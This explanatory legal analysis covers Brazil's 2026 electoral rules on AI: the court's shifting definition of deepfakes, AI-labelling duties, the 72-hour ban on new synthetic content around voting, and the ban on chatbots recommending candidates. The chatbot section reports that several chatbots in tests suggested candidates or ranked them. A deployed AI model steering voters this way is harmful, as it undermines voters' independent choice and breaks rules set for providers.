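In May the court unanimously held that the deepfake offence does not require proof that the content could mislead a voter. In September the majority made realism part of the definition. Under Terra's wording this is close to a reversal, because content that cannot confuse anyone would no longer be a deepfake. Under Meio News's wording the two rulings are somewhat easier to reconcile, because the prosecution would have to show that the clip looks real but not that anybody might believe it.

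The advertising condition was a smaller change, because the TSE (2026) had already said in the Leitão judgment that article 9-C prohibits deepfakes in electoral propaganda. Leitão's video was plainly campaign material, so the judges had no reason in May to consider how to treat other deepfakes.

Terra reported that the new interpretation would apply from the day of the ruling. In 2012, however, the Supreme Court held that when the TSE changes its case law during an election, the change can take effect only from the next election. A complainant who loses a later case could therefore argue that the stricter reading from the Leitão case should have governed the whole 2026 campaign. The TSE could reply that it had never settled what "deepfake" meant, and that the August disagreements prove it. That reply is plausible, but a unanimous judgment four months earlier weakens it.

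### Four examples under the new definition

If a campaign uses AI to draw a rival as a puppet and posts the animation in September, it is not a deepfake, because no viewer would mistake the drawing for a recording, even though the rival is recognisable. The campaign still has to label it, and the separate ban on false facts still applies to what the puppet does or says. If the animation used a realistic clone of the rival's voice, it could be a deepfake despite the cartoon face, because the definition covers image or voice.

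Suppose the campaign posts a lifelike AI video of a retired governor backing its candidate, with his permission and a clear label. Article 9-C makes his consent irrelevant. The label raises a harder question, because a lawyer could use Terra's wording to argue that a voter who reads the label is not confused.

The argument probably fails. Mendonça applies the labelling rules to synthetic content in general and the stricter ban only to lifelike content. If a label made lifelike content legal too, the deepfake ban would add almost nothing, because the labelling rules already forbid unlabelled videos. The video would therefore probably be illegal in September, though the same video played to delegates in July might be lawful, as the PL's was.

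The ban covers audio alone. Realism is easier to achieve without a picture, because listeners have fewer clues and expect a voice message on a phone to sound a little rough. If a campaign sends thousands of voters a message in a senator's cloned voice, the message meets every condition.

The advertising condition matters more for messages sent between friends. Under Article 33 of the resolution, the rules on electoral advertising do not apply to messages that individuals send consensually, in private or in restricted groups. Since the deepfake ban now applies only to advertising, it probably does not cover someone who forwards the clip of the cloned senator to a family group. It would still cover the person who made the clip for a campaign, though that person may be hard to find.

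The celebrity endorsements in Leitão's Fortaleza video were synthetic, showed real people and served as campaign material. The only doubt is whether they were realistic enough to meet the September definition of a deepfake. His lawyers cited the video's crudeness in his defence in May, without success, but it would matter a great deal under that definition.

The result is uncertain because the judges in May did not need to decide how real the video looked. In a similar municipal case today, the regional court would have to decide that question, and the TSE could do little to change the answer on a special appeal. Although the new definition gives regional courts the same question to answer, they have no common standard for answering it, because the definition does not settle how attentive the imagined viewer is. This is less of a problem in a presidential race, where complaints go straight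 to the TSE, which can judge the facts itself.

### The gap and the free-speech reply

The main criticism of the ruling is that it exempts the video that prompted it. A party can show a lifelike synthetic politician at its convention, stream the event nationwide, and avoid the deepfake ban if judges classify the message as internal support. The court also rejected the federation's removal request, so voters could still watch the stream in late September, when posting the same clip as campaign material would probably be illegal.

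The gap is wider for flattering fakes than for hostile ones. TSE case law treats a pre-campaign attack as early advertising if it spreads claims the speaker knows to be false or damages a future candidate's honour. A party that showed delegates a realistic fake of a rival confessing to a crime would struggle to call it an expression of support. A fabricated endorsement is easier to present as internal party business, particularly when the person shown is a known ally.

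Defenders of the ruling can argue that a ban on political speech should be narrow, and that the PL did what regulators usually ask by disclosing that the video was AI-generated. As Stanciuc observed, the campaign's argument is hard to dismiss if the rules aim to prevent deception. Defenders can also argue that parties need room to run their own meetings, and that viewers don't need a judge to protect them from a simulation they already know is AI-generated.

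This reply defends the realism requirement very well, because the requirement permits parody, cartoons and obvious jokes, which the May reading had made illegal without much benefit to voters. The reply is less persuasive about the convention. Disclosure was a good reason to clear the PL, but the majority relied instead on who the message was for. On that reasoning, a party that showed its delegates a realistic avatar with no warning might also escape the deepfake ban, although it could still face a complaint under the labelling rules.

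The court could have ruled more narrowly, holding that the avatar was lawful because nobody had concealed what it was, while still banning undisclosed fakes at streamed conventions. That would have protected the speech that the PL's defenders cared about. But it would also have meant that a label can sometimes make a realistic fake lawful, which is hard to reconcile with the text and drafting history of article 9-C.

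### The pending suits

On the day of the judgment, Jornal de Brasília reported that the more than 50 suits the ruling could affect included cases about videos that simulated political support and cases about opinion polls that did not exist. What became of these suits is unclear. The *tese* did not decide them automatically, because each judge still had to apply it to a particular piece of content.

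The change puts suits over simulated support most at risk. A complaint about a lifelike endorsement posted after 16 August should survive. A complaint about an unconvincing fake is much weaker than it was in August, and one about a video shown at a convention may fail however realistic the video is.

An invented poll shown as a graphic with made-up percentages does not imitate a person, so it was never a deepfake. The ban on false content and the law against fraudulent polls apply better to it. The September definition matters if the video also has a synthetic newsreader announcing the numbers, because the judge must then decide how real the newsreader looks.

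## The duty to label AI content and the Lindbergh Farias post

AI content that is neither a deepfake nor false is generally legal in a Brazilian campaign if it carries a label, as Article 9-B of Resolution 23.610 requires. On 14 August 2026 the TSE applied this rule when it unanimously upheld an order to take down an Instagram video by the federal deputy Lindbergh Farias. The order allowed him to repost the video with a label. Experiments suggest that labels make viewers somewhat more sceptical, but that a convincing fake still influences people who know it is fake.

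### What the label must say and where it goes

Whoever is responsible for the advertising must disclose that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and which technology was used. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), this duty covers AI used to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. The list does not include written text, so a candidate who reads out a speech drafted by a chatbot apparently does not have to disclose that.

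The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and its position depends on the format. Audio must begin with the notice. A still image needs a visible label or watermark, and its audio description must also mention the AI. A video must meet the requirements for both audio and still images. Printed material needs a notice on every page or side that uses AI content. A campaign that mentions AI only in the caption under a video has therefore probably not complied.

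In March 2026 the TSE extended the labeling duty to "equivalent technology", which makes it harder for a campaign to argue that its software was not AI. The article still does not specify whether a campaign must name the product or whether the words "made with AI" are enough.

### Edits that need no label

Article 9-B exempts three groups of edits:

- **Quality:** adjustments that improve the picture or sound.
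- **Visual identity:** graphic elements, jingles or title sequences, and logos.
- **Customary marketing:** techniques that campaigns commonly use, such as a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to have posed for one photograph.

The first exemption clearly covers removing wind noise from a speech, but it probably does not cover making a candidate look twenty years younger, because that changes the candidate's appearance rather than the quality of the recording.

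The exemption for customary marketing is the hardest to justify. A montage of a little-known candidate beside a popular governor shows a meeting that may never have happened, and voters could take it as evidence that the two are close. The court presumably exempted such pictures because Brazilian campaigns have printed them for decades. But the exemption is open-ended, because more uses of AI become customary as more campaigns adopt it. Ordinary users also disagree about where to draw the line. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels on images, recorded both the view that minor manipulations need no label and the view that every partly AI-generated image needs one.

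### The declaration field for boosted content

The March resolution also requires providers that sell boosting for political content to offer a specific field where advertisers can declare the use of AI or equivalent technology. Filling in this field does not replace the label on the advertisement itself.

The field creates a record that a judge can use later, because an advertiser who leaves it blank will find it harder to blame a missing label on an oversight. It does little against someone who intends to deceive, since the provider only collects the advertiser's own statement. The article does not require the provider to check the answer or show it to viewers. The field also covers only paid distribution, so it does not apply to a politician who posts a video for free to hundreds of thousands of followers.

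### The football video

Farias, a member of Lula's Workers' Party, posted his video on 13 June 2026, two months before campaign advertising became legal. The TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) describes a simulated football match with images resembling Lula, Farias and Flávio Bolsonaro, in which Lula's side beat its opponents.

The caption claimed that Lula was thrashing the *famílicia quadrilheira* on public security. *Famílicia* merges the Portuguese words for "family" and "militia", and *quadrilheira* describes it as a gang. Militias are armed groups that control parts of Rio de Janeiro. The caption said organised crime had taken over Rio and accused Flávio's side of wanting to let the same happen to the Brazilian state. It ended with hopes for Brazil's sixth World Cup title and Lula's fourth term.

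Flávio's party, the PL, complained that the post was negative electoral advertising published before the permitted date. It also argued that the video used AI without a clear disclosure, and that its realistic images of Flávio in a demeaning fictional scene came close to a deepfake. By the party's count, the video had 30,600 views and 283 shares, on a profile with about 727,000 followers.

André Mendonça, the rapporteur, granted part of what the party wanted in an interim order:

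| The PL's request | Mendonça's decision |
|---|---|
| Remove the post | Granted, within 24 hours |
| Stop Farias from reposting the video or something substantially equivalent | Granted only for versions without a clear label |
| Block copies by hash, a digital fingerprint that identifies a file | Refused for the time being |
| Remove the content from all of Meta's platforms | Refused for the time being |
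| Alert other platforms in advance | Refused for the time being |

Farias risked a daily fine if he disobeyed, but the order did not punish him for the original post. Instagram had to remove the post and report to the court.

Mendonça refused the wider measures because automatic blocking could also remove legitimate criticism, journalism and discussion of the dispute. For example, a news programme reporting on the video would have to show some of it. He allowed the PL to return with the addresses of specific copies, or with evidence of coordinated sharing or attempts to evade the order.

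### The fault was the missing label

A Brazilian court can grant an interim order only if the claim is probably right and waiting risks harm. Mendonça found a breach probable because the post used realistic synthetic images to convey a negative electoral message, with no visible warning. He wrote that satire, football metaphors and harsh criticism of Flávio were acceptable, but that the images did not look like caricatures and might confuse people who watch short videos quickly and out of context.

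The terms of the order show that the missing label mattered most. Farias could republish the video with the same caption as long as he labelled it. A label would not have fixed the problem if the message or the early date had been unlawful in itself.

The timing still mattered because it determined whether the labelling duty applied. Article 9-B refers to electoral advertising, which was not yet allowed in June, but article 3-C extends both the labelling duty and the deepfake ban beyond the campaign period. Mendonça did not cite article 3-C, although he described the duty as applying in a "political-electoral context". He called the post early negative advertising without examining in detail whether it met the court's usual tests for that offence.

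Mendonça's treatment of the caption is less clear. In his vote to the full court, he distinguished political criticism, which can include claims that a candidate tolerates crime or is close to criminals, from factual accusations, which need some basis in reality. His examples of factual accusations were claims that a candidate took money from a criminal organisation or belonged to a gang. The caption called the Bolsonaros a gang, which is very close to the second example. He said only that such expressions could count as exaggerated criticism in some contexts, and he did not decide whether this one did.

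The danger of harm is the weakest part of the decision. The court's summary refers to the post's "high reach", but the post had 30,600 views, equal to about 4% of Farias's follower count. Mendonça relied more on how quickly videos can spread and how hard it is to reverse their effects. That is a fair point about social media in general, but it would justify the urgent removal of almost any unlabelled political video.

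### Why all seven judges agreed

The judges were divided over deepfakes that week, but they did not have to define the term to find that the post lacked a label. The order was also easy to support because it did not restrict Farias's criticism and denied the PL's broadest requests.

Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but held that the video broke the deepfake ban as well as the labelling duty, and that neither breach depends on whether voters could be misled. He saw the falsehood in making people appear to say things they never said. That reasoning does not fully fit the video, because the ruling describes a football match and does not mention any invented speech. It is also hard to reconcile with the order that let Farias repost the video with a label, since a label does not make a deepfake lawful.

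The majority faces the same difficulty under the September definition, which turns on realism and electoral advertising. Mendonça had already found that Farias's video was electoral advertising and showed real people realistically enough to confuse part of the public. On those findings, the video that Farias could legally repost with a label in August looks like a banned deepfake under the September definition. Farias could answer that nobody would mistake a match between an 80-year-old president and his rivals for a real recording. But if so, the risk of confusion that justified the urgent removal was also small.

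### What labels do to viewers' beliefs

The resolution is based on the assumption that voters will judge a video better if they know how it was made. Some evidence supports this for still images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two survey experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw posts containing misleading AI-generated images, with or without a label. Labels reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile, which is a real effect but leaves many people believing the claim. Labels reduced willingness to share the posts by less, 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

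AI labels do less to counter an argument than a picture. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, even though 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British experiment, found that people rated a text as less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label did not change their support for the policy discussed.

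*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, the research closest to the deepfake problem, reports three experiments using videos of people appearing to confess to wrongdoing. Warning participants beforehand that the specific video was a deepfake weakened its influence but did not remove it. Even participants who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake were more inclined to think the person guilty. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not help people identify the video as fake, but it made them less likely to see the person as guilty.

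*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found the same partial effect in two more experiments, which used a video of a witness accusing someone. Viewers who saw the warning considered the video less reliable, but the video still affected their judgement of guilt. Giving them reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective.

### Side effects on true and unlabelled content

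Labels can also make people doubt content that is true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 participants, in which labels reduced belief even when the claim accompanying the AI-generated media was accurate. In a smaller experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. The increased credibility of false posts is surprising and conflicts with the American image experiments, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

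Labels also affect unlabelled posts, because people may take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this in Germany with Instagram-style posts. Seeing labelled content made unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic, and this increase was about one-fifth the size of the decrease a label caused for the image it was on. If these effects add up, five unlabelled fakes would together gain about as much credibility as one labelled fake loses. The extra trust is useful when the unlabelled image is genuine, so the harm depends on how many fakes circulate without labels.

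### What the evidence means for article 9-B

These experiments did not test the TSE's label during a Brazilian campaign, and voters scrolling through Instagram may pay less attention than people answering a survey. The results still give reason to doubt that labelling is enough for lifelike videos of real people. If a fake confession influences viewers who know it is fake, a label cannot fully protect the person shown. This is a better argument for banning some labelled content than the claim that voters will miss the label.

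The case for labelling is stronger for ordinary AI illustrations, where the main risk is that people mistake them for photographs. A label corrects some of those mistakes without removing the speech. But article 9-B requires a statement of how the content was made, not of whether it is misleading. A candidate who illustrates accurate hospital figures with an AI-generated ward must attach the same notice as one who illustrates invented figures, and may lose credibility for it. In Farias's case, viewers would have learned from a label that the match was artificial, but not whether the accusations in the caption were true.

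Campaigns also have a reason not to comply. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label content under European law, reports from earlier research that engagement can fall when posts carry an AI label, which could discourage people from disclosing. A campaign that leaves its AI content unlabelled avoids that loss, and its posts may seem more credible because others carry labels. The rule therefore depends on someone finding unlabelled content, and the TSE has given platforms a reason to look by making them liable for unlabelled material they fail to take down.

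## The ban on new AI content in the days around the vote

The 72-hour ban is in paragraph 3-A of article 9-B. It prohibits new AI content showing candidates or public figures, even if labeled, and lasts until 24 hours after the vote. It applied around both voting days, 4 and 25 October. Because deceptive fakes were already mostly illegal, the ban mainly affects AI material that is legal during the rest of the campaign.

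### What paragraph 3-A prohibits

The ban covers publishing and republishing, even when unpaid, as well as paid boosting. An ordinary user who publicly shares a forbidden clip can therefore break the rule, as can the campaign that posted it.

The ban covers only new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or *manifestação* of a candidate or public figure. *Manifestação* means a statement or other expression, so an AI-made graphic with an invented quotation might count even without a face or a voice. The paragraph does not define "public figure". A cabinet minister qualifies and a famous singer probably does, so the ban would probably also cover celebrity endorsements like the ones in the Fortaleza video.

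AI material without such a person stays legal. A campaign could publish a labelled AI picture of a planned hospital on the Friday before the vote. Some press accounts made the ban sound wider. Crítica's *Eleições* (2026), for example, said that electoral advertising using AI was prohibited altogether.

Invented voters also fall outside the ban. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in August that videos of AI-generated voters announcing their choice for president had 7.4 million views. Paragraph 3-A does not apply to these videos unless they also show or quote a candidate or public figure. The deepfake ban may still apply if the voters look real.

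When somebody breaks the 72-hour ban, the provider must remove the content immediately, on its own initiative or on a judge's order. The person responsible can also face the same inquiry into abuse that follows a deepfake.

The adopted text covers content that "uses" a person's image, voice or statement. Nunes Marques described the ban more narrowly in his written vote, which the TSE published with the resolution, referring to content that "modifies" them. Richter also described the ban as one on modifications. A campaign that places a genuine clip of its candidate in front of an AI-generated crowd uses her image without modifying it, so only the adopted wording clearly applies.

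Article 9-B exempts adjustments to picture and sound quality from the labelling duty, but paragraph 3-A does not repeat the exemption. Read literally, paragraph 3-A would stop a candidate from posting a new photograph of herself that her phone had sharpened with AI. A judge would probably not apply it that way, since a sharper photograph would not surprise anyone.

### What the ban adds to older rules

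*Boca de urna* is last-minute canvassing around polling places. The Brazilian press calls its online version *boca de urna digital*, and the TSE had restricted it before 2026. According to the news site Brasil de Fato, the October 2022 resolution that the Supreme Court refused to suspend also banned paid online campaigning from 48 hours before voting day until 24 hours after it. A similar limit on boosting entered the standing rules in 2024, according to Artigo 19.

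A stricter rule applies on polling day. A 2024 guide from São Paulo's regional electoral court, TRE-SP, lists publishing or boosting new content online as a crime on that day, whether or not the content involves AI.

The 72-hour ban therefore matters most for unpaid posts on the Thursday, Friday and Saturday before the vote and on the Monday after it. It also stops campaigns from paying to boost new AI content on the Thursday, when they may still boost other advertising.

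Artigo 19 doubted in March that the new paragraph added much. The deepfake ban applied at all times, so the new rule might only prohibit deepfakes that were already illegal. The organisation thought the court had probably meant to ban even lawful, labelled content as a precaution, but found the wording unclear.

The September ruling on the synthetic Bolsonaro weakened this objection. Once the court had limited deepfakes to realistic audio and video, the two bans covered clearly different material:

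| Labelled AI content in a campaign post | Rest of the campaign | During the 72-hour ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelike video of a candidate | Probably an illegal deepfake | Illegal |
| Cartoon video of a candidate | Legal | Illegal |
| Lifelike still image of a candidate | Legal unless it spreads harmful falsehoods | Illegal |
| Picture of a planned hospital | Legal | Legal, except as a new post on polling day |

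### The reason for the ban

Nunes Marques wrote that the ban would keep unwanted surprises out of the "most critical" period of the election. He did not explain why the period was critical, but the usual explanation is that too little time remains for corrections or for the right of reply, a procedure that lets candidates answer attacks. A Crítica gave this reason for the stricter rules before a vote.

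Artigo 19 presumes that the court had a case from Argentina in mind when it adopted the ban. Hours before the 2025 legislative election in the city of Buenos Aires, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party colleague Silvia Lospennato had withdrawn and urging people to vote for her opponent, Manuel Adorni. A denial published the next day would have come too late for any Lospennato supporter who had believed the video and already voted.

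The Buenos Aires video shows why late fakes are dangerous, but not why Brazil needed paragraph 3-A. The video imitated a real politician and spread a false claim, so it would have broken both bans in article 9-C on any day of a Brazilian campaign. The case supports removing such videos faster, but it does not justify prohibiting labelled cartoons.

Banning new AI content in the 24 hours after the vote needs a different justification, which Nunes Marques did not give. A fake can no longer change votes by then, but an invented concession speech or confession of fraud could cause unrest while officials announce the results. In 2022, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro began blocking highways within hours of his defeat. The risk of unrest is a good reason to keep lifelike fakes offline on Sunday night, though it hardly applies to an AI-drawn cartoon of the winner.

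### When the two bans began and ended

The polls were due to open at 8:00 and close at 17:00, Brasília time, on both Sundays. The ban therefore ended at 17:00 on Monday 5 October for the first round and at 17:00 on Monday 26 October for the runoff. In Manaus, which is an hour behind Brasília, it ended at 16:00 local time.

The start of the ban is less clear. Paragraph 3-A refers to the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after the *término do pleito*, the end of the vote. The natural reading is that both periods are counted from the close of voting, and O Popular (2026) counted them this way. But Yuge (2026), in *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação*, counted the 72 hours back from the opening of the polls. In its 2026 guide, TRE-SP counted back from the *pleito*, the vote, without specifying an hour.

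The TSE's own count is in its election calendar. There the TSE (2026) lists Thursday 1 October and Thursday 22 October as the dates from which the ban applies, also without an hour. If a date without an hour means the whole day, the ban began at midnight:

| Starting point | First round | Runoff | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours before the polls close | 17:00 on 1 October to 17:00 on 5 October | 17:00 on 22 October to 17:00 on 26 October | 96 hours |
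| 72 hours before the polls open | 8:00 on 1 October to 17:00 on 5 October | 8:00 on 22 October to 17:00 on 26 October | 105 hours |
| Start of the day in the court's calendar | 0:00 on 1 October to 17:00 on 5 October | 0:00 on 22 October to 17:00 on 26 October | 113 hours |

If a campaign posted a labelled cartoon of its candidate at 10:00 on Thursday 1 October, the post was legal if the ban is counted from the close of voting and illegal under the other two ways of counting. A cautious campaign would have followed the calendar and stopped on Wednesday night. A campaign that posted on Thursday morning would still have a good defence, because the calendar entry refers back to article 9-B and a list of dates is a poor basis for adding 17 hours to a ban on speech. It is unclear which hour the platforms used as the start of the ban.

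Thursday was also the last day before the first round for rallies, free airtime on radio and television, and broadcast debates, which could run until 7:00 on Friday. For the runoff, the court's calendar allowed airtime and debates until Friday 23 October, when the AI ban had already begun, however its start is calculated. Campaigns could respond to a debate that night with genuine clips but not with new AI versions of the candidates. Paragraph 3-A is not limited to the internet, so it seems to have applied to new AI scenes in the final television advertisements too.

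### Old videos, satire and private messages

Suppose a campaign posts a labelled AI cartoon of its candidate before the ban begins, and a supporter shares it during the ban. The share is probably legal, because the cartoon is no longer new. The law on polling-day crimes supports this reading, since it prohibits new posts but lets earlier ones stay online. "Republishing" would then mean sharing something that first appeared during the ban. If the supporter adds a new AI voice-over, the result is arguably new content.

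This reading fits Nunes Marques's concern about surprises, but it leaves a gap. An obscure account can post a clip on Wednesday, and a network of supporters can spread it widely on Saturday. The clip would not count as new under the rule, even though almost everyone who saw it would be seeing it for the first time. Platforms would also have trouble dating a video from another service.

If a voter posts a new, satirical AI drawing of the finance minister as a pickpocket on the Friday before the vote, a literal reading of paragraph 3-A prohibits it, even if it is labeled. The paragraph applies because the drawing is new and synthetic and shows a public figure. It would not cover an identical drawing made by hand.

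The voter has two defences. First, article 9-B regulates electoral advertising, so its 72-hour ban should not cover a joke that has nothing to do with winning votes. Second, article 27 of the same resolution allows limits on an identifiable voter's online speech only if it offends the honour or image of candidates or parties, or spreads facts the voter knows to be false. The joke does neither, because the minister it targets is not a candidate and an obvious caricature does not state a fact.

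Those defences should protect most individual satirists if a case reaches a judge. They would not help a campaign that posted the drawing to attack the government, and they do not stop a platform from removing the drawing as a precaution.

Article 33 exempts private messages and restricted groups, so the ban does not apply to someone who sends a new AI clip of a candidate to a friend on WhatsApp. The exemption does not cover a campaign that sends the clip to thousands of strangers.

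The exemption keeps the court out of private conversations, with good reason, but a fake released close to the vote can then keep spreading where rivals and fact-checkers are least likely to see it. The resolution sets no maximum size for a "restricted" group, so the exemption could cover one with hundreds of members.

### The two voting weekends

The 72-hour runoff ban covered only new AI content, so Lula's campaign still needed a judge to suspend posts that were already online. On 21 October, the eve of the ban, Nunes Marques suspended posts with artificial content after the campaign complained about 32 profiles, according to Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The newspaper published the story at 22:24, about an hour and a half before the ban's start date in the court's calendar.

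Voters had also seen plenty of AI material before the first ban began. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports that VigIA, a monitoring project run by the fact-checking agency Lupa, examined 920 pieces of AI content and classed 554 as deepfakes. Only 371 carried a label, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). The count covered 40 days of the campaign and, if it began on 16 August, ended on 24 September, a week before the ban.

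Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reports that the most common use of AI in the campaign was to fake endorsements, in deepfakes with millions of views. A new fake endorsement by a public figure would have broken the 72-hour ban, but copies of an old one would have been illegal only under the general rules.

It is unclear how many new fakes appeared between 1 and 5 October or between 22 and 26 October, or how many the platforms removed or missed. The campaign-wide counts do not show this, and they give no reason to assume that either weekend was quiet. They do suggest a problem with compliance, because people who had ignored the labelling rule for weeks had little reason to obey a stricter rule for four days. Meanwhile, campaigns that labelled their AI content had to stop publishing it.

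### Lawful speech and late fakes

The main objection to the ban is that it silences lawful speech in the last days before people vote. A labelled cartoon that is legal on Wednesday becomes illegal by Thursday evening, even though it hasn't changed. Candidates with little money also lose a cheap way to make campaign material while they may still be introducing themselves to voters. This loss is modest, because they can record a video on a phone instead. The loss is greater for satirists, whose work may depend on showing politicians in situations that never happened.

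The ban also does not fully match its justification. If the problem is that candidates have no time to answer, a misleadingly edited clip of a real interview or a recording by a human impersonator is just as dangerous the night before the vote as an AI video. Paragraph 3-A covers neither, because it depends on how the content was made, regardless of whether it misleads.

Supporters of the ban can reply that even a fast court cannot correct a late fake in time. In the Farias case, Mendonça's order allowed 24 hours to remove the post. The same deadline, set on the Saturday evening before an election, would fall after the polls had closed. A simple ban lets a platform act before then, because its staff only have to establish that a clip is new, is AI-made and shows a candidate or public figure. They do not have to decide whether it is realistic, false or likely to harm a candidate.

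Labels do not remove the danger either, as the experiments on fake confessions showed. Even with a label, a lifelike fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could therefore do damage on the eve of a vote, when the candidate would have no time to repair it.

This reply is convincing for lifelike content. The ban on new AI content is especially useful for still images, which the deepfake ban doesn't cover, because a judge may not have time in the last three days before the vote to decide whether an image conveys a harmful falsehood.

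The reply is much weaker for caricature, because a rival has no false impression to correct if everyone can see that the image is a drawing. The court accepted this distinction in its September ruling, but paragraph 3-A still covers cartoons.

Wrongful removals are also harder to correct during such a short ban. Because providers are jointly liable, they have a reason to remove doubtful posts. The March resolution guarantees users an explanation and an internal appeal for some removals, such as removals of lies about voting machines. Artigo 19 criticised this guarantee as too limited, and it does not expressly cover the 72-hour ban. A user whose old cartoon is removed on Friday can ask a judge to restore it, but may not get it back until after the election.

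A ban limited to lifelike content, including still images, would have stopped the late fakes that are hardest to answer, while letting campaigns and satirists publish labelled cartoons until the day before the vote. Platforms would have made mistakes because they had to judge realism quickly, but the deepfake ban already requires them to make that judgement during the rest of the campaign.

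## The ban on chatbots recommending candidates

Article 28, paragraph 1-C, of Resolution 23.610 prohibits companies that offer AI systems from ranking candidates, recommending them or advising users how to vote, even when a user asks. The TSE added it in March 2026, together with a ban on making sexual images of candidates. In tests that year, the main chatbots often declined to endorse anyone but listed candidates in some order, and several suggested a name. The resolution does not define "rank", so it is unclear whether such lists break the rule.

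### What paragraph 1-C prohibits

In January, Cármen Lúcia warned that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote, according to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, was among the organisations that wanted the court to stop chatbots from endorsing candidates. The text that the TSE adopted goes well beyond endorsements. Providers of AI systems may not:

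- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances
- give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly
- create or alter photographs, videos or other audiovisual records with sex, nudity or pornography involving a candidate
- produce electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women

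Nunes Marques wrote that the ban on recommendations would keep algorithms from interfering in how voters decide. The ban applies to the provider, so a voter who asks ChatGPT to recommend a candidate does nothing illegal.

Brazilian law lets newspapers endorse candidates but forbids radio and television stations from giving any candidate privileged treatment during the campaign. The court has in effect treated chatbots like broadcasters, although chatbot companies don't hold public licences to use scarce frequencies as broadcasters do.

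It is also unclear when the ban begins to cover individual politicians. The paragraph refers to "candidates", whom parties had until 15 August to register, while other articles of the resolution mention pre-candidates separately. A provider could therefore argue that it was free to rank likely contenders in April, as long as it did not rank their parties. The wording gives this argument some support, although this reading would leave voters unprotected in the months when the group of candidates is still forming.

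### Sexual images and political violence

The ban on sexual images fills a gap in the deepfake ban, which does not cover still pictures and applies only to electoral advertising. Under paragraph 1-C, a provider breaches the ban as soon as its system makes the image, even if the user never publishes it. There is no exception for consent. The ban protects men too, although Nunes Marques justified it mainly as a defence of women's dignity. The ban does not protect a journalist, a minister who is not running or a candidate's daughter. It may not cover a drawing, since the text refers to photographs, videos and other audiovisual records.

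The risk was already familiar when the court voted, because in the weeks around New Year users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had used it to digitally undress real women in photographs on a large scale. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it filed with the court, describes automated checks on image requests and finished images. It is unclear how many sexual fakes of candidates people made during the 2026 campaign, or whether a judge applied this ban to any of them.

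The last prohibition relies on a 2021 law that defines political violence against women as conduct meant to prevent, obstruct or restrict their political rights. An advertisement telling a candidate to withdraw because she is a woman would clearly meet this definition, while one attacking her tax policy would not.

### Campaigns' own chatbots and avatars

A campaign can still run a chatbot that asks for votes if it follows the older rules in article 9-B, which require disclosure and forbid simulated conversations with real people. Floriano de Azevedo Marques said in June that a candidate could have a "friendly avatar" as long as voters knew AI was involved (Coutinho, 2026, *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*). Since the September ruling, a lifelike avatar would probably be illegal.

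The old and new rules overlap when a campaign builds its assistant on a commercial AI model. Voters expect a party's chatbot to recommend the party's candidate, but the company that supplies the model also "offers AI systems", and paragraph 1-C has no exception for campaigns. OpenAI's terms avoid the problem by prohibiting campaign chatbots aimed at the public. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections* (2026) reports that a July review found no specific provisions on campaign chatbots or avatars in the policies of WhatsApp and Telegram.

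### Three questions a voter might ask

The ban is easiest to apply when a user asks a chatbot, "Who should I vote for?" The chatbot can explain how to find the candidates' registered programmes and offer to summarise them, but it may not recommend a candidate.

The question "Which candidate's plan is closest to my views?" is harder to judge, because the user supplies the values and asks only for a match. Online questionnaires have long done this for voters in Europe. Paragraph 1-C probably prohibits a chatbot from answering, since naming the closest candidate suggests a candidate, and giving each one a percentage ranks them all. The chatbot could instead describe what every candidate proposes on the subjects the user cares about and leave the matching to the user.

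If a user asks a chatbot to compare two candidates on taxes, the answer should be legal if it describes both plans from equivalent sources and in similar detail. It becomes an opinion if the chatbot adds that one plan is more realistic. Many answers fall between these two and are harder to classify. For example, if independent economists have found that one plan would cause a budget shortfall, reporting this disfavours a candidate, but leaving it out makes the comparison worse.

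Lists of candidates raise another problem, because any list has an order. A chatbot that sorts candidates by competence ranks them in a way that matters to voters, while one that lists them alphabetically does not. Sorting them by their standing in a published poll is disputed, because the result is a ranking, but it comes from the poll's respondents and any newspaper can print it.

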